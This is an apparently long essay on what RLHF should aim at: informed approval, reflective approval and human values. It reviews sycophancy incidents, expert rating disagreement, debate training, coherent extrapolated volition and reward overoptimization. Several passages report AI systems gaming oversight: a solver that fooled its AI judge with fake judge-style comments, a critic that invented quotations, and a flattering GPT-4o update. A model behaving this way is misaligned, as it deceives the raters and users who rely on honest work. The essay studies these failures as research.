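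There is now good reason to distrust these widely known figures as a measure of ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training set-up unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence partial because they didn't rerun everything, but they consider the bugs alone serious enough to threaten the original conclusions.

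The figures from before training are also high, and they depend less on the disputed step. Given three minutes and a long passage, people accepted over 40% of these wrong answers from a model that had never been trained to please them. The gap between the rater's judgment and an informed one was therefore large before training, regardless of how training changes it.

### An update that users liked

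Much of the debate about that experiment concerns paid annotators, who have instructions and are supposed to check the answers they rate. Chandna and colleagues stress that annotators' feedback differs in important ways from that of a product's users, who rate answers to their own questions and may like being agreed with.

OpenAI ran into the second kind of problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on April 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

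Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the model because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

The testers' unease reflected informed approval better than the thumbs-up did. They had compared many conversations and knew how earlier versions behaved, while a user who enjoyed one flattering answer had little reason to wonder whether other users got the same praise. The episode isn't a clean measurement, because OpenAI combined several changes in the update, including changes to memory and newer data, and thought that each might have contributed. It also didn't publish the A/B results in a form that would let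 anyone calculate how often users and experts disagreed.

It can be hard to find out whether users have been flattered by asking them, because someone who believes the praise will report that the answer was accurate and helpful. The five reward models described in the previous section, which leaned toward a user's mistaken suggestion, could have learned that preference from raters who believed such praise.

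### When the experts disagree

Giving more weight to experts, as OpenAI's experience might suggest, helps only so far as the experts agree, and in mental health they often don't. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented users. The psychiatrists scored each response on eight factors, such as empathy and severity of potential harm, using a five-point scale. They had detailed descriptions of what each score meant and had practised together for 90 minutes.

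The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 count as poor. The correlation was 0.269 across all ratings combined, 0.295 on the best single factor, and only 0.087 on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do.

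Interviews explained much of this. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a high score for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Hardly any did, so Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. Both had coherent reasons, and neither had overlooked anything in the text.

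The correlation of 0.087 counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist always scored two points lower than another, they would still choose the same response from every pair, and RLHF normally uses pairs. Expert C's nearly constant scores suggest that they would call most pairs a tie on boundaries rather than reverse Expert A's choices. The study therefore doesn't show how often the psychiatrists would choose different responses, which is the disagreement that matters for a reward model. Three psychiatrists are also too few to represent a profession.

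Still, the average deviation between them was largest on some of the most dangerous subjects. It was 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for responses to people with ADHD.

Some of this disagreement might disappear with more facts. The psychiatrists saw a single exchange and knew nothing about the user's history, access to help or later actions. Expert C was strict partly because of these gaps. But the psychiatrists also disagreed about how heavily to penalize a chatbot for a safe but cold response, and knowing the user's full history wouldn't necessarily settle that.

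Suppose two of three experts prefer a response without a disclaimer, the third prefers one with it, and a company collects the same number of comparisons from each. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the version without the disclaimer scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 points, higher. A model that maximizes the score will leave the disclaimer out for every user, even though one in three experts preferred it. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that keep the disagreement in the data instead of averaging it away. With those methods, a company would know whose approval it was training toward, but it would still have to choose whose approval to use.

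### Giving the rater a critic

When a rater lacks time or skill, another model could point out what they've missed. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge who may know less than either of them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested a version of this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model gives the ratings. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model than the one being trained, and no person judged any of the debates.

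The task was competition mathematics, where the researchers could check the answers but didn't use them in training. In the basic version, a model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct, with the share of votes in favour as the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, reading the solution and arguing against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against.

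Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments made to look like the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

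| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

On these figures, debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. That compares the peak accuracy of each run, and the absolute gain is only about two points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A company working on problems without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it wouldn't know when to stop training against the judge alone.

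The critic didn't become an honest adviser. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for votes against the solver, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers let it write at any length, it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments, so they had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although the solver mostly used its reply to make accusations and write in capital letters.

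Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions well when that was its only task, but improved very slowly when it had to convince the judge of the true verdict. So a model may be able to identify what an informed rater would need to be told and still have trouble getting a weaker judge to accept it.

These results may or may not carry over to human raters. Kenton and colleagues review earlier experiments on reading comprehension. In the first of these, debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later work found that debates helped when strong human debaters took part but not when GPT-4 did. A person is unlikely to fall for a comment written to look like their own verdict, but may be more easily swayed by fatigue, flattery or boredom than Gemini.

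Mathematics is also an easy case for debate, because the judge already has every concept it needs to follow a critic's argument. The judge model could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. ARC's objection concerns facts that people have no concepts for. A critic who knew the diamond was fake could say so in one sentence, but if the evidence depended on physics the judge had never learned, the judge would have no better reason to believe the critic than to believe the video.

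## When informed approval, reflective approval and human values come apart

With a critic, a complete log or an extra hour, a rater can learn the facts they were missing, but not what to care about. A rater who wants summaries about exam grades could read every study of later school start times, learn that pupils slept forty minutes longer and did no better in exams, and still mark down a draft that gives space to sleep. A few years later, after waking their own tired teenager every morning, the same rater might think that rested pupils matter whatever their grades, even if the research hadn't changed.

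Informed approval holds the rater's values fixed, while reflective approval lets them change. The two are hard to separate when learning a fact immediately changes what someone values. For example, a person may lose their contempt for a rival on learning that it began as envy. To find their informed approval, we would have to ask what they would say if they knew about the envy and still felt the contempt, and it isn't obvious that anyone could stay in that state for long.

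### Fred's diamond and Fred's hatred

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to say what a very powerful AI should aim for if its builders don't trust their own moral views. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Fred would need to learn only one fact to ask for box B instead, so this is a case of informed approval.

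Fred also decides to kill a man called Steve, and says it's because Steve hurts people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve. This verdict depends on what sort of person Fred wants to be, and better information about Steve wouldn't produce it.

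*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) applies the same treatment to everyone at once. Its definition has four main clauses:

| What people would want if they... | Yudkowsky's illustration | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred asks for box B | Beliefs |
| "thought faster" | After another week's thought, someone finds a simpler way to reach a banana | Plans |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred no longer wants Steve dead | Values |
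| "had grown up farther together" | People influence one another, instead of each deciding alone in a padded cell | Values, through other people |

The AI acts only where the results converge and people's wishes support one another. Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* means that the extrapolation has several possible results. *Muddle* means that the person contradicts themselves, like someone who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The rater who missed the false citation is a short distance from the informed verdict, since they would agree as soon as someone told them what the study measured. Valuing sleep for its own sake may be a medium distance away, because the person would need long argument or experience to get there. At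 a long distance, the person as they are now can't understand the result.

Yudkowsky would let the wishes of our distant future selves rule things out more readily than require them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could grasp. He wouldn't have an AI fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, though he might have it stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the extrapolation of people's wishes becomes too chaotic, he thinks the AI should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

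He is much stricter about people, who he thinks shouldn't act on a friend's extrapolated wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. A chatbot that withheld an answer because its user would disapprove of the question after ten years' reflection would be acting much like a friend who interferes in this way.

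### Approval upon reflection

Paul Christiano's version starts with one person instead of humanity. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. Indirect normativity is the general approach of specifying how to find out what is good and leaving the AI to work out the answer.

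Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short form of the definition, also by Christiano. The value of a possible world $w$ is

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be, after an idealized process of reflection}$$

An AI that used this definition would choose the action with the highest expected $U$. But to calculate that expectation, it would need an account of what follows from an action and a probability for each possible world, and philosophers disagree about how to supply them. Christiano therefore suggests applying the same process to actions:

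$$U'(a) = \text{how good I would judge } a \text{ to be, after an idealized process of reflection}$$

The imagined person can settle the philosophical questions while reflecting, and until then the AI treats the answers as uncertain. The person also has less to work out, because judging an action requires no more knowledge than the AI has, as with approval-directed agents. People would therefore be less likely to reflect for so long that they became very different from who they are now.

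Neither formula specifies how long the reflection lasts. $U'$ is close to informed approval if the rater reflects for an afternoon, but may be closer to CEV for one person if the rater reflects for centuries, with better memory and new company. "Approval upon reflection" therefore covers a range of targets, and a model could correctly predict the rater's verdict after an afternoon of reflection but badly mispredict it after a century.

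### Do idealized attitudes define what matters?

Philosophers debated this kind of definition long before anyone proposed it for AI. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. For example, a dislike of all dogs that began with one bite in childhood might not survive it.

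Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make things worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without error. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, in this case clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus's own desires don't matter directly. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a drink or want to learn about dehydration, but can still see that Lonnie would benefit from drinking and from learning about it.

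In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis defined valuing something as wanting to want it. A thoughtful addict may desire the drug without valuing it. On his theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, that is, if we imagined as fully as possible what it would be like.

If a person's values are defined by what they would approve of after ideal reflection, reflective approval and human values nearly coincide, and a model that predicted reflective approval well would rarely mispredict human values. Moral realists think that some things matter whatever anyone's idealized attitudes are, so reflection is at best good evidence of what matters. If a rater enjoys other people's pain and would still enjoy it after any amount of thought, a realist can say that the rater is wrong. Someone who defines values by the rater's own reflection has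 to count cruelty among the rater's values, though they can add, as Railton does, that what is morally right depends on everyone's interests.

David Sobel attacked these definitions in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives, an adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it's like to live in some Amish communities is not knowing what the rest of society offers. Someone who already knows can't have that experience, so no one could be fully informed about every life open to them. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how the adviser experienced the later ones, and a different order might lead to different advice. Erasing the adviser's memory after each life would prevent this, but the adviser would need all the memories back at the end to compare the lives, and Sobel doubted that someone who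 received them all at once would be a trustworthy judge. Such an adviser might also regard ordinary existence much as we regard severe brain damage, and advise the ordinary person that they would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raised a further doubt about the authority of a fully informed adviser. What someone gets from an experience depends on their temperament and abilities. A timid person and a bold one can climb the same cliff and learn different things about climbing. To appreciate every life as someone living it would, the adviser would need to have, or take on, many temperaments. It's then unclear why the timid person should care what this adviser wants for them.

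One reply to Sobel is to limit the reflection to information that bears on the choice. Most of his impossible comparisons then don't arise. For example, a rater can judge two summaries of research on school hours without having lived as an Amish farmer. This works well for narrow tasks but much less well for advice about whether to emigrate or have children.

The death wish needs a different answer. The definition could be based on what the adviser would want out of concern for the ordinary person, instead of what the adviser would want on taking that person's place. The theory would then depend heavily on concern and would need to explain what it involves. Sobel later defended idealization in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), arguing that information matters because it gives people a more accurate idea of what they are favouring. That is a good reason to correct a belief about milk,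 but a weaker reason to trust a self who has lived a thousand lives.

The order of experiences is harder to deal with. A rater might come to value sleep if they read one book first, and discipline if they read another first. In that case, there may be no fact about what the rater would approve of on reflection. Letting the rater choose the conditions for reflection helps only if they would choose consistently. Members of a cult generally endorse the way they joined, so a rater's endorsement of the process afterwards does little to show that the process was a good one.

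Yudkowsky's position doesn't fully match either side. He says he can only take the answer he would give after such growth and call it "the right answer", which makes his own reflective approval the standard for him. But he also writes that humanity's CEV has "no moral authority", and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his mind if he disagreed with it.

### Values that evolution supplied

Even a very good process of reflection has to start from the values people already have. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider arguments for distrusting some of those values because of where they came from.

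Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct. Some philosophers use these arguments against particular values, such as retribution, self-interest or the priority people give to their own species, while others use them against all moral values.

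For a realist, the danger is that reflection starts from mistaken beliefs and never corrects them. Dale and Saad show that defining values by reflection gives only incomplete protection, even though it leaves no independent standard for evolution to have missed. Suppose a person thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief after reflecting on all the facts, including how evolution produced it. On the reflective definition, evidence about the belief's evolutionary origin is then evidence that it is false. Evolution may also have influenced the belief that values depend on attitudes.

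Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are extremely controversial, but the arguments matter even if they fail, because an AI could find a bad one convincing. A well-behaved AI might not encounter such an argument until after training, and ordinary ratings don't prepare it for that. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on how an adult without special training responds to one. Experts would do better, but they disagree, and they have written too little to train a large model on.

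They recommend that an AI err toward changing its values too little, because people may be able to correct a value it wrongly keeps, whereas wrongly dropping one could make it dangerous at once. They propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only if its members largely agree. To test the idea, they suggest giving three copies of GPT-4 different philosophies, showing them invented evidence that the badness of premature death is an evolutionary illusion, and having them vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person for a slightly larger budget. The test requires consensus, so a single refusal would block the killing.

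If each member had a 10% chance of voting for the killing, independently of the others, all three would do so in one case in a thousand. But three copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent. If a clever argument works on one copy, it may work on all three, and the chance of a unanimous vote for the killing could be close to 10%. Dale and Saad also mention using different architectures and training data, which should help more than different instructions.

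### The same choice, opposite preferences

Reflection is supposed to remove a person's mistakes and keep their real values, so someone has to decide which are the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to decide this.

They divide a person into a *reward function* $R$, which says how much the person wants each thing, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Suppose a rater always picks the draft with the impressive citation. Two explanations fit perfectly:

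$$\text{picks the draft with the highest } R: \quad R(\text{cited}) = 1,\; R(\text{honest}) = 0$$
$$\text{picks the draft with the lowest } R: \quad R(\text{cited}) = -1,\; R(\text{honest}) = 0$$

Several explanations fit a rater who chooses drafts with citations. The rater may want citations and choose well, or dislike citations and reliably choose what they dislike. A third explanation is that the rater wants nothing and picks cited drafts mechanically. All three fit the choices as well as the explanation most people would give, that the rater wants accuracy and had too little time to check. Observing more choices doesn't help, because each explanation can account for every choice the rater would ever make.

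Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in such cases, fails too. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three strange ones need little more than that, because a short program can build each of them from a record of what the person does. The sensible explanation also has to include which choices were errors and how large the errors were. For example, people will pay a different amount for goods when they have just seen an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include such differences.

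Suppose this extra description takes 5,000 bits, a number invented for illustration. If each extra bit halves an explanation's starting odds, the sensible explanation's odds start lower by a factor of $2^{5000}$. Observing more behaviour can't close the gap, because all the explanations predict the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are complex, and they support this with informal arguments. They do prove that an explanation and its mirror image have similar complexity.

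People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Lang and Forré's method of correcting ratings for what the rater believed relies on one such assumption, that the rater is trying to choose what they value.

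A language model can learn from text what people usually call a mistake, so it can easily describe the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, but developers still need a reason to prefer that explanation. Reflective approval offers one by treating the verdict a person reaches after reflection as showing what they wanted all along. A good enough predictor could estimate that verdict without separating the person's wants from their errors. But trusting the later verdict over the earlier one is a normative assumption that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. People's judgments of their own rationality also aren't very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

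### How far people's verdicts move

*Deliberative polls* are the closest thing to a direct test of how discussion affects opinions. Organisers poll a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issues in moderated groups and question experts, then poll them again. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report on 523 American voters who did this over a long weekend in 2019. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%.

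At least 39% of the Republicans must therefore have stopped supporting the policy, and more if others started supporting it. That is a large change for a few days. But the poll measured opinions about policies, which can change when people learn what a policy would do. The figures don't show how much of the shift came from facts, how much from changed values and how much from spending a weekend with courteous strangers. Different briefings might also have shifted opinions in another direction.

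Research on happiness compares a person's verdicts at different times. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds, during which the water warmed by one degree and became slightly less painful. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 participants chose the longer one, which included all the pain of the shorter trial and more, but ended less painfully.

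A participant who is told this might change their choice. Another might answer that the memory lasts longer than the pain and is worth 30 seconds of discomfort. The experiment can't show which answer participants would endorse after long thought, because both answers are reasonable and reflect different views of what matters.

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, asked 41 students about a holiday before, during and after it. The students predicted and remembered stronger feelings, both good and bad, than they reported at the time. Their remembered feelings best predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth similarly recalls reading in a textbook on well-being that different measures of happiness don't correlate very well. He also recalls that long commutes harm people's happiness far more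 than they expect, while bereavement and crippling injury usually do less lasting harm than they expect. A model trained on ratings people give when they buy something would learn from their predictions, while one trained on ratings they give that evening would learn from their memories. In neither case would the rater have compared prediction with memory and decided how much each should count.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The researchers have good reason to think that being less willing to repair the relationship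 is harmful, but the experiments measured only immediate ratings and intentions. They don't show what the participants thought a year later, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Ratings were lower than usual when users seemed to have acted on the model's value judgments or its scripts for what to do, and some of them expressed regret. Users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

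This is the most direct evidence that immediate approval and later judgment can conflict, and it comes from real use. But it doesn't measure reflective approval. The researchers could see regret only if the user mentioned it in the conversation, and someone who never discovers that a belief is false won't regret holding it. Regret also depends on luck. If a model gives the same sensible advice to 100 people and it turns out badly for ten, those ten may regret following it, although the advice was equally good for all of them.

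### When people would still differ

Some of today's disagreement among raters may come from missing facts, as it partly did among the three psychiatrists, but reflection might not remove the rest. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) argued that fully rational people would converge in what they want. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects the earlier book's account of how reason can criticise a person's basic desires, and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent. Lewis was more doubtful about convergence. He thought that if people's idealized attitudes would differ, nothing would fully deserve to be called a value, though we might go on using the word loosely.

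*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the difficulty with two people. A hunter-gatherer wants to hunt well and become chief, and a computer scientist wants to know whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life (a simple grid simulation) could die out. The hunter-gatherer would need a great deal of education to want what the computer scientist wants, and might lose interest in becoming chief along the way. If both reflected for long enough, they might agree, but perhaps only because the same education had replaced what each of them cared about.

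Many alignment methods avoid the question by referring to a single set of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two common assumptions: that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their aggregate preferences. The second assumption requires a rule for combining people's preferences. Different rules can give different targets, even if everyone's reflective approval is known exactly.

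CEV considers how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If we multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority would outweigh the majority whenever its preference was more than six times as strong. He gives no such formula, and it would require a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes. He also wants it to be easier to block a collective wish than to create one.

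In Yudkowsky's worst case, only 20% of humanity cares about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might even vote to exclude the 20% from future decisions. Yudkowsky accepts that CEV, as he defines it, allows this. He declines to add a bill of rights because it would impose the programmers' values on everyone else, and he expects that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. The only safeguard he offers is an off switch, perhaps controlled by a *Last Judge* who approves or rejects the predicted outcome, though a judge from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might well have rejected it.

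A company that trains a model on ratings makes a crude choice about whose approval counts when it hires the raters. Suppose a training method could work out exactly what each of InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors would approve of after a lifetime's reflection, and suppose 2% of humanity would hold some important view after the same reflection. Even if the contractors were a random sample of humanity, there would be about a 45% chance that none of them would hold that view.

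## How far apart the targets get under stronger optimization and in new situations

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre asks why a slightly wrong target would be catastrophic. If ratings are off in a predictable direction, an AI that pursues them will lose some value where they are off, which sounds bad but not lethal. Wentworth agrees that a target would be fine if it were only slightly wrong everywhere. But he thinks ratings are very far from what people want in many situations, and he worries about those situations.

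### Slightly wrong everywhere, or very wrong somewhere

Wentworth's point about approximations has a short proof. Let $U$ be an option's value by the standard that counts, such as informed approval, and let $S$ be the score that the AI pursues. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Then

$$U(\text{best option by } U) - U(\text{best option by } S) \le 2\varepsilon$$

because $S$ can overrate its favourite by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the truly best option by at most $\varepsilon$. The number of options doesn't matter. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the AI loses at most 0.2, whether it chooses from ten drafts or ten trillion.

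Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and drifted toward light, easy books. Light books were not new, so this looks to him like a failure of approximation. But the page count was already a poor approximation for light books. It had tracked what he wanted only while he was choosing books for other reasons. The example doesn't refute Wentworth's condition, though Tyre reached the options that the page count got wrong without a superhuman search.

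Wentworth and Tyre both allow exceptions. Wentworth says the score can be less accurate for options that both standards rate very low, since nobody will pick those. Tyre says errors don't matter in situations that will almost never arise, but he accepts that powerful AI will create options nobody has thought of.

Tyre's main reply is that enough examples might pin down every dimension that matters. He compares learning from a trillion examples of happy situations to drawing a boundary around a region, which is easier than hitting a point. The AI could then produce something strange that was still good. Tyre wouldn't mind if it replaced biological people with computer emulations who were enjoying themselves, but he would be horrified if it produced figures that acted happy and felt nothing. He thinks a trillion examples might rule out the unfeeling figures while still allowing the emulations.

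Wentworth thinks an AI that pursued such a concept might turn out all right, though he expects the AI to pursue the ratings instead. Tyre's argument also has a gap. Everyone in a trillion real picnics and camping trips is conscious, so the labels can't separate people having fun from things that only look like people having fun. Invented examples could, but only for differences that someone has thought to include.

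### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a model writes many drafts and returns the one with the highest score, where the score is the draft's true value plus an independent error. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the average true value of a draft with score $s$:

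$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid S = s] = s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(U)}{\text{Var}(U) + \text{Var}(\text{error})} = \frac{s}{2}$$

A draft that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, so selecting on the score delivers half the apparent gain.

| Drafts to choose from | Score of the chosen draft | Its true value | True value if chosen by true value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
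| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

Regret and the value of the draft the user gets both triple from the first row to the last, so searching harder with this kind of error is disappointing but still worthwhile.

The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In the next table, the error still has a variance of 1 but follows a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

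| Score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

About one draft in a trillion scores above 10 when the error is normally distributed, compared with about one in 4,500 when it is heavy-tailed. Nearly all of the high-scoring drafts in the heavy-tailed case score that high because of a very large error, so their true value is close to that of a draft picked at random.

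Developers usually try to prevent this by penalizing a model for drifting from where it started. They measure the drift by *KL divergence*, which is zero for an unchanged model and about 0.19 nats for a system that returns the better of two drafts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely. If the score has heavy-tailed errors and true value isn't heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an average score as high as you like, with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like, and are no better than the original model.

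A model can raise its average score a lot with little KL divergence by very occasionally giving an extreme answer. In the heavy-tailed example, a model could return a draft that scores above 10,000 once in every 1,000 answers. This would raise its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. With normal error, the same divergence could raise the average score by at most 0.3. The theorem shows that policies like the heavy-tailed one exist, but training might not find one, because fewer than one draft in a trillion scores above 10,000 before training.

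Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true value rise without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and they show that a weaker one isn't enough. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad drafts perfectly, but its scores for middling drafts, those within one point of average, have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. About one draft in 800 is then a middling draft that scores above 6, while only one in a billion is good enough to deserve such a score, so a search for very high scores will return middling drafts.

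In tests of two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for strings of text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have required 13 nats and raised the average score by two or three hundredths of a point. The paper warns that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, since heavy tails are common elsewhere, as in financial returns.

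### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens to real reward models under pressure. Human ratings cost too much to collect on the scale they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the rater. Its verdicts trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and a language model was then optimized against each of these. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the large model's score followed

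$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The first formula is for choosing the best of $n$ drafts and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at the start, and $\beta$ sets how soon the small reward model's mistakes take over. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses its whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, best-of-$n$ quality would peak at about 1,400 drafts, and choosing from 200 billion would be no better than taking the first draft. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

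Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with reward model size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the language model larger didn't make quality peak earlier.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they only halve the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better in that data, but beyond some length they stop improving. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that errors depend on quality, so that the features that earn an undeserved score also make an answer worse. In the comments on the Tyre–Wentworth dialogue, one reader objects to describing a score as true value plus error. If the score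 and the value are different functions, the "error" is the difference between them and can't be independent of either.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

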